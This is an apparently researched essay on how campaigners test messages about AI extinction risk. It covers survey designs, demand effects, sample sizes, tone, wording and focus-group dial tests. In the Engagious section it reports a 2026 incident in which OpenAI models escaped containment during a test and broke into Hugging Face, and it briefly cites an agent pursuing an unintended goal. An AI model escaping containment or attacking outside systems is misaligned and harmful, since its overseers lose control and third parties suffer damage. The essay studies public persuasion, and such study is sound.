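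The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, did worst, possibly because of its wording. AI Impacts wrote that the median members of expert groups often put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at figures such as 0.4% to 5%. Participants' own estimates started at an average of 24% and a median of 11%. Anyone who began at 24% and trusted the experts had good reason to lower their estimate. The result shows that quoting a low number to people with a higher estimate can reduce it, but leaves open whether expert warnings persuade people. A text built around Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% might have done better.

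Public views have moved since these polls. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and counts them as aware if they mention AI, robots or computers without a prompt. *AI X-risk in the News* reports that the share rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023, an increase of 78% (the paper mistakenly says 178%). *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the result of a later survey of 300 people. In September 2026, the research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These answers can't be converted into a median probability to compare with the 11% of 2024. But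 if people now start with higher estimates, an expert estimate of 5% would lower them by more than it did then.

### Asking the same people before and after

In a pre/post test, researchers ask a group of people a question, show them a message and ask the question again. These tests are cheap and need no comparison group, and several of the best-known results on AI risk come from them.

The Existential Risk Observatory ran ten such surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands, most likely the first sizeable test of news coverage of the topic. According to its *Paper Summary*, participants read or watched one item, such as a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning or a 500-word explanation from Vox. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On the question about three events, 40% of participants ranked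 AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. That share ranged from 26% to 64% across the surveys.

The study shows that people give higher numbers immediately after such an item, but things other than persuasion could contribute to the rise. Someone who has just watched a video about AI ending the human race will have AI in mind when asked to list causes of extinction, whether or not the video was convincing. That person may also guess what answer the researcher wants and give it out of politeness, which psychologists call a demand effect. The scoring was also flawed, because the Observatory counted a higher answer as increased awareness but a lower answer as no change. Under that rule, 20% of participants in the main AI Impacts round would count as gaining awareness, and the 15% whose answers fell would count as unchanged. The averages avoid this problem because they include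 changes in both directions.

The Observatory's follow-up in April 2023 tested seven items on 350 Americans and added a scale of concern from 0 to 10. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points after every item. Again there was no control group, and nobody checked whether the effects lasted. Both studies recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A reader of the Observatory's summary warned that the averages may not hold for the general public because Prolific's participants are unusually liberal and educated, and 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

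Another reader objected to the outcome itself, and did not want success to mean that more people "have a new nightmare to stress them out". The Observatory replied that people can handle the news and have a right to it. A third reader suggested asking instead whether society should fund research to make AI safer. That question would measure a constructive response to the argument, but would be just as open to demand effects.

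#### The Harvard event

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares both put on the event and wrote the study.

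The survey asked for the probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, assuming that companies go ahead largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven ranges. Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median went from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean is the better guide here because a median near the edge of a range can cross it when only a few people move.

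People new to the subject moved most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the argument, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and 2 lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have engaged more with Kestin's challenges, such as his question of whether training on human writing makes language models easier to align, but they acknowledge that two people are very little evidence. They also asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed how much some people thought they had known beforehand.

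The study's findings may not apply to other people, because the attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their median answer before the talk was 50%, while AI researchers' median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Agreement had little room to rise and reached 96% after the talk, though the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

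Attendees also chose whether to complete both surveys. About 180 people came, 129 answered before the talk and 113 after it, and 40 answered only the first time. Some of those 40 may have left early because the talk didn't convince them. If none of them had changed their estimate, the average rise for everyone who answered the first survey would be about 4 points rather than 6, so dropping out probably doesn't explain the whole result. Social pressure is harder to rule out because people answered in the same room as the speaker, though anonymity would have reduced it.

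#### When answers drift by themselves

A pre/post test can also show a change when nobody has changed their mind, because of regression to the mean. Suppose 100 people all believe the risk is about 20%, but each randomly answers 10% or 30% with equal probability. About 50 say 10% in the first survey. If those 50 are surveyed again, about half say 10% and half say 30%, so their average rises from 10% to 20% even though they have seen no message. The average for the 50 who first said 30% falls to 20%, and the average for all 100 stays the same.

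Regression to the mean is a danger when researchers select people by their first answer. A campaign group that reports how far its message moved "sceptics" will find movement even if the message was useless, and it will find that committed believers became less worried. The same thing happens if a group recruits people when they are unusually alarmed, such as the day after a frightening news story, and surveys them again a month later. The Harvard results show little sign of regression. The researchers report an average for everyone, and people's first estimates did not significantly predict who moved.

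### Asking people whether they changed

A tester can ask people after they read a message whether it changed their view, without surveying them beforehand. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, did this in a pilot study with 100 Americans. He randomly assigned each person one of four texts, which covered expert opinion, AI systems that take their goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, and a story about gradually losing control. Twenty people from Prolific and five of Wilson's friends or family read each text. After about three minutes' reading, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

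Graham and Coppock (2021) show in *Asking About Attitude Change* why such figures can be far too high. When asked whether something changed their attitude, many people report their attitude instead of the change. In 2017 a pollster asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely. Most of them presumably meant that they supported him anyway. Similarly, a reader who has worried about AI for years may tell Wilson that his text made them "more concerned" because that is the closest available answer to "I am worried".

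Graham and Coppock checked such answers against randomised tests. In one test, participants read a profile of Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said it made no difference. The researchers also gave some people the same profile without the accusation, and asked everyone how likely they were to vote for him. On a seven-point scale, the accusation lowered support for Cornish by 2 points among Republicans but did not change it among Democrats, whose support was already low. The answers to the direct question were therefore wrong about which party's support the accusation reduced. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* corrects four details of the paper and leaves its conclusions unchanged.

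It is better to ask people for their present view and then what they would have answered if they had not known the information. Graham and Coppock call this the counterfactual format. People still misjudge how much their views changed, but by less than when asked directly. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* compared the two formats after a new variant of the Covid virus appeared. With the direct question, 39% of people said they had become more concerned, compared with 17% in the counterfactual format. Wilson's subject and sample were different, so his 79% might shrink by a different amount, but it can't serve as an estimate of how many people his texts persuaded.

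Wilson's random assignment was sound and allowed him to compare the texts with one another. The story about gradual loss of control had the highest average score and the text about literal goals the lowest, but, as he says, the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation). He wrongly cites an effect size, Cohen's f (0.228 for concern), as confirmation that the texts shifted people's views. In this design, f measures how far apart the four texts' averages were, so it would have been zero if all four had been very persuasive but equally so. He needed a control group to find out whether the texts worked at all.

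### What random assignment adds

In a randomised test with a control group, the estimate of a message's effect is a difference in means:

effect = average answer in the message group − average answer in the control group

Suppose the average estimate of extinction risk rises from 20% to 27% among people who read a message, and from 20% to 24% among people who read an article about gardening. The control group's estimate may have risen because answering the question once made people think harder about it, or because worrying news broke in the meantime. Whatever the cause, it affected both groups, so researchers running a randomised test can remove it by subtracting the control group's rise, which leaves an effect of 3 points. With only a pre/post test, they would attribute all 7 points to the message. Regression to the mean cancels out in the same way, even among sceptics, as long as the sceptics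 are assigned to the two groups at random.

Demand effects are harder to cancel out, because only the message group reads an argument and feels pressure to agree with it. An early test had this problem. In 2016 Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read one of five essays, chosen by the last digit of their birth date. This was close to random assignment, since birth dates are unrelated to opinions about AI. Four essays argued that AI is risky, and the fifth, a placebo, discussed whether people live in a simulation. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) reports that concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a 10-point scale. Readers of the four AI essays were significantly more concerned afterward than readers of the placebo, and the differences among the four were not significant.

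A commenter objected that people could easily tell the real essays from the placebo, and might have raised their answers to be polite to a popular blogger. Alexander had foreseen part of this problem and asked only half of the participants for their views beforehand, so the others had no earlier answer to raise. Both halves gave similar results, which is evidence against one kind of demand effect, in which people deliberately go above their first answer. But readers could still have given a high answer out of politeness without having an earlier one to compare it with. Testers can reduce the problem by hiding the survey's purpose, mixing the AI question with others, or asking it again later in what looks like an unrelated survey.

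Alexander surveyed readers again after a month, which almost nobody else in this field has done. About two-thirds of the effect remained, and readers of each AI essay were still significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo. Of the 3,627 people who answered the first survey, 2,347 answered the second. Another commenter wondered whether people put off by the topic had skipped the second survey. Random assignment keeps the groups comparable at follow-up only if people drop out at similar rates and for similar reasons in every group, so a careful tester reports each group's drop-out rate.

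Participants in a randomized test may also differ from other people. Only about 2% of Alexander's participants had never heard of the debate over AI risk. Those with just "a little familiarity" gained 0.8 points, which he judged not very different from the overall gain of 0.5. But they all read his blog, and may have been more willing than most people to finish a long essay on the subject.

### How many people a test needs

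For a yes-or-no outcome with *n* people in each group, of whom a share *p* say yes, the typical size of a chance difference between two groups, its standard error, is √(2p(1−p)/n). By the usual standards, a tester accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. To satisfy both, *d* has to be 2.8 times the standard error. Rearranging gives a rule that is easy to remember:

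n per group ≈ 16 × p(1−p) / d²

If half the people say yes, detecting a difference of *d* between two groups takes 4/d² people in each group. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes 4/0.05² = 1,600 people in each group, and detecting 2 points takes 4/0.02² = 10,000. Because *d* is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

Given each study's sample size, the same rule gives the smallest difference the study could reliably have detected between two of its messages on a question that splits people evenly.

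| Study | People per message | Smallest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 25 | 40 points |
| AI Impacts, main round | about 45 | 30 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 50 | 28 points |
| Slate Star Codex | about 725 | 7 points |

*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in writing a persuasive message, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side. The average differences were real but small. A message about AI risk is unlikely to outperform a competent alternative by 30 points, so a test with 45 people per message will usually miss whatever advantage it has.

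The AI Impacts ranking of arguments is a source of ideas to test, but it can't settle which argument is best. A tester needs about 300 readers per argument to distinguish one that makes 20% of readers raise their estimate of the risk from one that does so for 30%. The eleven texts also form 55 pairs, and even if all the texts worked equally well, two or three pairs would be expected to differ "significantly" by chance. The Existential Risk Observatory's follow-up was also too small. It suggested that trusted outlets are more effective, partly because awareness rose among 52% of those who read an article from The Economist and only about 30% of those who saw items from Fox News. Reliably detecting even a gap that wide takes about 80 people per item, and the Observatory had 50.

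The rule applies to comparisons between separate groups. The Harvard study could find a statistically significant shift with only 89 people because it compared each person with themselves, which removed the effect of lasting differences between people. A randomised test can get some of the same advantage by also asking everyone the question beforehand. If first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first answers cuts the required sample by roughly 64%, from 1,600 per group to fewer than 600. Asking beforehand may alert people to the purpose of the test, though Alexander found no sign that it changed his results. Anyone who wants separate results for Democrats and Republicans, or for young and old, needs the full number of people in each category.

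Some campaigns can afford samples of this size. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 participants on Prolific, or about $1.57 each, for a survey of a few minutes. At that price, comparing two messages would cost about $5,000 with 1,600 readers per message and about $31,000 with 10,000 per message. A group that plans to show its message to a few thousand people has no reason to pay the larger sum, since a 2-point advantage would change the minds of perhaps 60 of them. If a campaign expects to reach ten million people, the same advantage would change the minds of 200,000.

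## What can be varied: tone, wording, speaker and example

Two texts about AI risk by different writers usually differ in tone, vocabulary, length, speaker and examples. If one does better in a test, a campaign group that wants to turn it into a video, or write a better text, needs to know which feature made it more effective. The group can find out by changing one feature at a time or by testing planned combinations of features.

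Existing texts rarely differ in only one feature. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read passages about AI safety and then gave their views. They preferred an excerpt on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Their concern rose slightly after the reading, but too little to show that the passages had any effect. Even if Russell's excerpt had clearly done better than the others, the result would have been hard to use, because the excerpt also differed from them in author, argument and style.

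### Two features in one test

Suppose a campaign group wants to know whether to frighten people or give them hope, and whether a scientist or the head of an AI company should deliver the message. It edits one script into four versions, one for each combination of tone and speaker, keeping the length and argument the same. It randomly assigns each person one version, then asks whether they would support a law requiring safety tests. This is a two-by-two factorial design, meaning that it varies two features with two options each. The numbers below are invented.

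| Share in favour of the law | Scientist | Company head | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful tone | 48% | 36% | 42% |
| Hopeful tone | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 44% | 38% | |

The main effect of a feature is the difference it makes on average, across both options of the other feature. Fear beats hope by 42 − 40 = 2 points, and the scientist beats the company head by 44 − 38 = 6 points. The interaction is the amount by which the effect of tone depends on the speaker:

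interaction = (48 − 40) − (36 − 40) = 8 − (−4) = 12 points

A fearful tone adds 8 points when the scientist speaks and subtracts 4 when the company head does, perhaps because listeners wonder why he is building something that scares him. Someone who looked only at the average effect across both speakers would conclude that tone hardly matters.

If the group could have afforded only two versions, it might have compared the scientist's frightening video with the company head's hopeful one. It would have found an 8-point gap without knowing whether the tone or the speaker caused it. If it had credited the frightening tone, it might then have asked a company head to record a frightening video, which is the worst of the four combinations.

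A factorial design also saves money because it needs fewer participants. At 1,600 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 5 points, separate tests of tone and speaker would need 6,400 people. A factorial test needs only 3,200, because each person counts in both comparisons. Detecting an interaction between tone and speaker takes more people. The main effect of tone is the average of its effects for the two speakers, while the interaction is the difference between those effects, which makes its random error twice as large. A test with 3,200 people could reliably detect an interaction only if it were at least about 10 points. Detecting one of 5 points would take 12,800 people, far more than any test of AI risk messages described so far.

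### Tone

Johanna Roniger tested tone on 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Roniger randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

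The most effective article depended on the outcome measured. When participants rated existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 to 7, the fearful article raised ratings most, followed by the mixed and then the hopeful one. In the control group, 2% chose the highest rating, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. The fearful article also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, but average support was highest among those who read the hopeful one. Both the fearful and the hopeful article made people slightly more inclined to read or talk about the risks in the following six months.

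The differences in support for regulation among Roniger's three articles were not statistically significant, although an automatically generated summary on the forum where she published her results states that the hopeful appeal created greater support. The articles may still have differed in effectiveness, because the study could reliably detect only large differences. If the four groups were about the same size, each had about 300 people, and the gap on a yes-or-no question would have to be nearly 12 percentage points to be detected reliably.

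Roniger also tried to find out why the articles worked. Readers who felt more fear rated the risk higher, but readers found the fearful article less credible, which partly offset the gain in risk ratings. More fearful readers also supported regulation more. The hopeful article aroused less fear, but seems to have made up for this because its readers found it more credible and thought regulation would be more effective. This part of the analysis is weaker because readers were randomly assigned an article but not a level of fear. Someone already worried about AI might be more easily frightened by an article and also more in favour of a pause, even if the fright itself didn't change their views.

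The articles differed in information as well as mood. Someone who reads about efforts to reduce a risk may learn that a solution exists and support it without feeling more hopeful. A reader from the Existential Risk Observatory also pointed out that with only one article per emotion, some other property of the articles could explain the results. Several articles in each tone, preferably by different writers, would help rule that out. Roniger herself called the work highly imperfect and wrote that she had tested too many things without robust hypotheses.

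Her results still give campaigners a reason to decide on their goal before choosing a tone. Fear seems better for raising risk ratings, but a campaign for regulation should probably also explain why the regulation would work. People who see a large risk do not necessarily want regulation. Roniger noted that Republicans rated the risk higher but supported regulation less.

### Vivid stories

The story of one victim tends to move people more than statistics about harm. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. An experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia tested whether it also applies to risks from AI. The researchers wrote short stories about dangers such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem.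 Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

Concern rose after every story, but it rose significantly more after the versions with a victim. Readers also rated those versions as more vivid, and the researchers attributed the advantage to vividness based on their analysis. They had drafted the stories with ChatGPT and edited them to match in length and tone, so the comparison is cleaner than one between published articles. The stories also covered several dangers, so the advantage is unlikely to come from a quirk of one story. The overall rise in concern is weaker evidence because it is only a before-and-after change.

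Applying this to extinction is awkward because the danger would affect billions of people but has no victims yet to describe. But the most compelling story in the experiment was also hypothetical. It described the victim of a nerve agent that an AI system had designed, while the other stories came from news reports. An invented victim can therefore be compelling, at least when the threat is a weapon that people can easily picture. The experiment did not test whether this holds for an AI system that takes control of the future away from everyone.

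Greater concern is also weak evidence of understanding. The researchers contrasted a vivid argument, that AI systems could earn money and rent enough hardware to run billions of copies of themselves, with a well-known thought experiment in which someone asks an AI to make a second strawberry identical to the first down to its cells. They expected people to struggle to see why the strawberry request is dangerous. A reader objected that the example was meant to explain a technical difficulty to someone already deep in the conversation, not to raise concern. The reader thought concern was a reasonable measure of success only if people had also understood something true. A story about a nerve agent might increase concern while convincing people that criminals are the only problem.

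### Human-like wording

Writers often describe AI systems as thinking, deciding or wanting, and critics say this anthropomorphic language misleads the public about what the systems are. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes people's views. They used a two-by-two design that varied the wording (human-like or plain) and the technology (large language models or the recommendation systems that choose what people see on sites such as YouTube).

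The researchers took seven to eight pages of excerpts from published explanatory articles for each technology and edited them into two versions with the same content. For example, the human-like version included the statement that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version used the phrase "the mechanisms behind them". Between January and May 2026, they recruited 900 Americans through Prolific. They kept the 815 who passed a reading test, of whom 718 had read one of these four packets. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of AI, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety tests work and whether AI is good for society.

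An ordinary significance test cannot provide evidence that there is no effect, so Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the results are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as under the alternative hypothesis. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording for 12 of the 13 outcomes. It was inconclusive for the remaining outcome, whether AI will become as good as human teachers.

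Campaigners can therefore choose the more accurate phrase with little risk of losing their audience. But the result for loss of control was inconclusive in the language model packets alone, and language models are the systems that matter most to people who warn about extinction. The packets were also neutral explanations, so wording might matter more in a text about an AI system that schemes against its developers. The survey covered opinions about AI but didn't ask whether people think a system has to be conscious or malicious to be dangerous, a misunderstanding that plain wording should help to prevent.

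#### The "Doomsday" packet

To test whether anything people read in one sitting can change their minds about AI, Hou and colleagues gave another group a "Doomsday packet" of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI. One of the articles compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Of the people who read the packet, 97 passed the reading test.

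The packet gave these readers a less positive view of AI's effect on society (with a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (with a factor of about 37). The evidence was inconclusive on whether it made them more afraid of losing control of AI, which is the belief closest to existential risk.

These results compare answers before and after the reading. The question about society was the same both times, but for safety testing and loss of control, the researchers used one set of questions before and another after, to avoid repetition. Everyone got the sets in the same order, so if the second set was harder to agree with, agreement would have fallen even without the packet. The comparison between human-like and plain wording does not have this problem, because both groups answered the same questions in the same order.

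Hou and colleagues suggest that a text's substance may matter more than its style. That is plausible, but the Doomsday packet differed from the others in sources, tone and stance as well as substance. Hou and colleagues also report "strong evidence" that its readers later used more human-like language to describe a chatbot. The Bayes factor was only 2.67, and elsewhere in the paper they call a slightly higher Bayes factor weak evidence.

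### Benefits and risks

People who hear warnings about AI also hear from companies that it will cure diseases and make everyone richer. A survey experiment in May 2024 measured the effects of such warnings and promises separately. One group of Americans read a 426-word mock news article on the benefits of AI for health, jobs, public safety and education. Another read a 405-word article on its harms in the same areas, and a control group saw only a short definition of AI. The analysis included about 3,000 people.

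The negative article had the larger effect. On a scale from 1 to 7, it lowered people's expectations of AI's impact on daily life by 0.80 points, while the positive article raised them by 0.40. The negative article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points. The positive article did not significantly change that support, which suggests that companies can make people more enthusiastic about AI without turning them against rules for it.

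Readers of the negative article also became less inclined to believe science can overcome almost any problem and more inclined to think it creates new ones. The change was small, at 0.22 points. The question was about science as a whole, so the result does not show that people trusted scientists less, but a campaign that relies on scientists to deliver its warnings would still have reason to check whether the warnings reduce trust in them.

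Each article combined several arguments, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not separate the arguments' effects. An earlier experiment used a single sentence for each side, accompanied by pictures. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read neither sentence, 59% among those who read the positive one and 55% among those who read the negative one, even though the negative sentence mentioned the end of humanity. Longer articles may be more persuasive, but the two experiments also differed in their topics and dates.

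The 2024 researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so it may have kept more of its hasty respondents, which makes the groups slightly less comparable. Nobody in the experiment read both articles, so we can't predict from the results how well a warning would persuade people who also read a reply. The AI Impacts polls suggest that it may do badly, because estimates of the risk mostly fell when counterarguments followed the argument.

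### Wording that calms fears of a takeover

Some organisations test messages about AI with the opposite aim. The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to present social issues, wants people to see AI as a source of bias and injustice that policy can correct. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it is not conscious. It advises advocates to go on to describe the people involved at every stage, and to explain that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" society's biases. It also recommends appealing to justice and giving real examples, such as police software that sends more patrols to already over-policed neighbourhoods.

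The institute considers it a success that this definition counters the idea of AI as "an intelligent being that poses an existential threat". In its focus groups and interviews, people who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might take over seemed reassured when they read that AI has no consciousness. Discussion then moved to what people could do about AI. Groups that warn about extinction can use these recommendations to identify phrases that may weaken their message.

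A speaker who says that AI is not conscious may leave an audience thinking that it poses no danger. That conclusion is mistaken, since the CoinRun agent didn't need consciousness to run past its coin. The speaker could avoid this by adding immediately that a system can work towards a harmful result without feelings or awareness, though neither FrameWorks Institute nor anyone else discussed here has tested that combination.

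FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments run with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Researchers tested 32 short texts, and participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on the one they received. Control groups answered the questions without reading a text. The effects were modest. Compared with the control group, two texts about the people behind AI systems lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4.4% and 6.2%.

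Some of the texts came close to testing a single feature. One version of the echo metaphor described AI as echoing the biases of society, and another as echoing the interests of powerful people. The first raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by a statistically insignificant 1.75%, and the second by a significant 6.5%. FrameWorks Institute recommends combining the metaphor with the idea of power. However, the researchers compared each version only with the control group, not with the other version. With about 225 people per text, one version can reach statistical significance and the other miss it even if they work equally well. The same problem affects the choice of "justice" over "fairness" and "rights", which the institute tested in three texts with nearly identical structures. And with 32 texts and several outcomes for each, a few would beat the control group by chance.

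The surveys are also dated. They scored agreement with the statement "AI does not need human input" as a misconception, which was reasonable when they began, before ChatGPT, but is less so now that companies use AI agents widely. The recommendation to mention human involvement remains sound, but implying that someone is always supervising would mislead the audience.

### Speaker and example: the Engagious dial tests

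Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests on AI risk in the summer of 2026, the first on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women took part. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) concludes that one script in favour of safety rules can work with all of them. It has four steps:

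1. It starts with current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. It turns to emerging problems, using the Hugging Face incident as its example.
3. It moves on to future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, or AI threatens humans by itself.
4. It ends with government action. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, companies would have to report worrying incidents and have a "kill switch" for a crisis, and the United States would tighten export controls on AI chips. States could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres.

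Engagious chose this order because it expected audiences to accept a warning about catastrophic risk more readily from a speaker who had first addressed their present worries. It did not test the same steps in a different order, so the results do not show how much the order contributes. They also do not show whether a message about present worries alone would move people more than one about extinction alone.

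#### Why the company leaders failed

In July, participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. A campaign that only wants those policies may not need the catastrophic part of the script. But the script did not make catastrophe seem plausible, which matters to a campaign that also wants its audience to believe in the risk.

The July script argued that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Engagious says the argument failed because the dangers still looked like conjecture, and participants saw them as implausible fearmongering. An executive's warning is still a prediction, and accepting it requires trusting the person who makes it.

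The firm does not report why conservatives were unmoved. They may have distrusted these three men, or suspected them of advertising how powerful their products are, as many people did when Evan Hubinger published his estimate of extinction risk. An appeal to authority also did badly in the AI Impacts polls, where the argument from expert opinion came last. Other speakers, such as scientists with nothing to sell, might still do better, and the lists of expert signatories that campaigners show to legislators might still persuade them.

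#### What changed in August

For the August round, Engagious replaced the three company leaders in the script with a simple account of the break-in at Hugging Face and why it was worrying. OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July 2026 that the break-in was carried out by its own models, which had escaped containment during a test, as Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that the future problems no longer seemed implausible. It had not foreseen that the script would need a real example of harm.

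The firm changed other parts of the script at the same time. The August version acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. Participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*, which suggests that the comparison gave them a familiar way to think about the danger. The July script had also claimed that AI makes people dumber, which was unpersuasive because people who used AI didn't think it had made them dumber. The August script claimed instead that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, especially with liberals. A listener who agrees with the first part of a script may be more open to the rest, so this change could also have made the part about catastrophe more persuasive.

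The news also changed between the rounds as more details of the incident came out. In August, conservatives still disliked "more regulation" as an idea, but they grudgingly accepted specific measures. Some conservative men worried that rules for American companies would not bind China, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals who liked the measures doubted that companies would obey them or that the government would enforce them competently.

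Engagious also played a script that promised great benefits from AI in health, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of the claims, including that AI would solve its own energy problem or serve as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. This is encouraging for campaigners, but AI companies might write a more convincing script.

These focus group results are qualitative. The firm's summary includes no group sizes or dial scores, so readers can't tell how large the "sizable" effect was or how much the groups varied. Participants also hear one another's reactions, and a few horrified people can influence the rest. The tests are a good source of ideas for a script, and they revealed a weakness that its writers had missed, but they don't measure how much the incident persuades people.

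Replacing the company leaders with the incident in the August script also changed two features at once, the source and the kind of evidence, which was now an event instead of a prediction. A two-by-two test could separate them by giving people a script with the warnings, the incident, both or neither, and keeping everything else the same. Engagious tried the warnings and the incident only separately. The warnings might have worked well after the incident, once the audience had a reason to take them seriously, or they might have made the script worse by reminding conservatives of people they distrust.

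Such a test should also measure what people learn from the example. A listener might conclude from the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI needs better computer security, which is reasonable but leaves out the problem of misaligned goals. Asking listeners how to prevent a similar incident would show which lesson they took.

The effect of the incident may already have changed since August. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes a letter in which Republican senator Josh Hawley put 16 questions to Altman about the attack and called OpenAI's test reckless. People who have followed the story since then will be less surprised by it than the August groups were. Attention from a Republican senator might make conservatives take it more seriously. A new test would have to ask participants what they already knew.

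## Human extinction or nearer harms: which topic moves people to act

The Engagious script covers jobs, children and catastrophe in turn. A petition, poster or short video usually has room for only one main topic. Campaigners disagree about whether it should be human extinction or a harm that people can already see, though many of them agree about the danger itself. Trippenbach and colleagues want rules that would reduce the risk of extinction, but they advise campaigners to seek public support by talking about jobs and children, because they doubt that extinction will get enough people to act.

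Other groups put nearer harms first for their own sake. AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* reports that the institute's leaders think AI has to matter to people as something that affects their material lives. In *Move slow and fix things*, from the foundation Luminate, campaigns director Alaphia Zoyab said the British public needed reassurance that today's harms would take priority over a distant "AI apocalypse". Social Change Lab's *AI is on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes a small civil society response divided between people who address present harms and people who prioritise extinction.

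ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) state the risk of extinction plainly. ControlAI does so in its briefings to legislators, and MIRI's leaders put it in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI, which organises protests, wants a mass movement on the subject and made its case in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*. One argument for speaking plainly is that listeners take their cue from the speaker. Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that people who raise the danger as if it embarrassed them invite others to dismiss it. Another argument is that what people worry about affects what they ask for. Someone worried about losing a job has reason to demand retraining or better unemployment pay, but little reason to demand that governments stop companies from building superhuman AI.

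### How MaxDiff ranks messages

The best-known evidence for leading with nearer harms is a test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran on 20 and 21 October 2025 with 1,063 Americans from online panels. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

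The study used MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling. Each participant completed 15 rounds. In each round, they saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling. With 1,063 participants, each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18).

Researchers usually fit a statistical model to the choices, but a simple score shows the idea:

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

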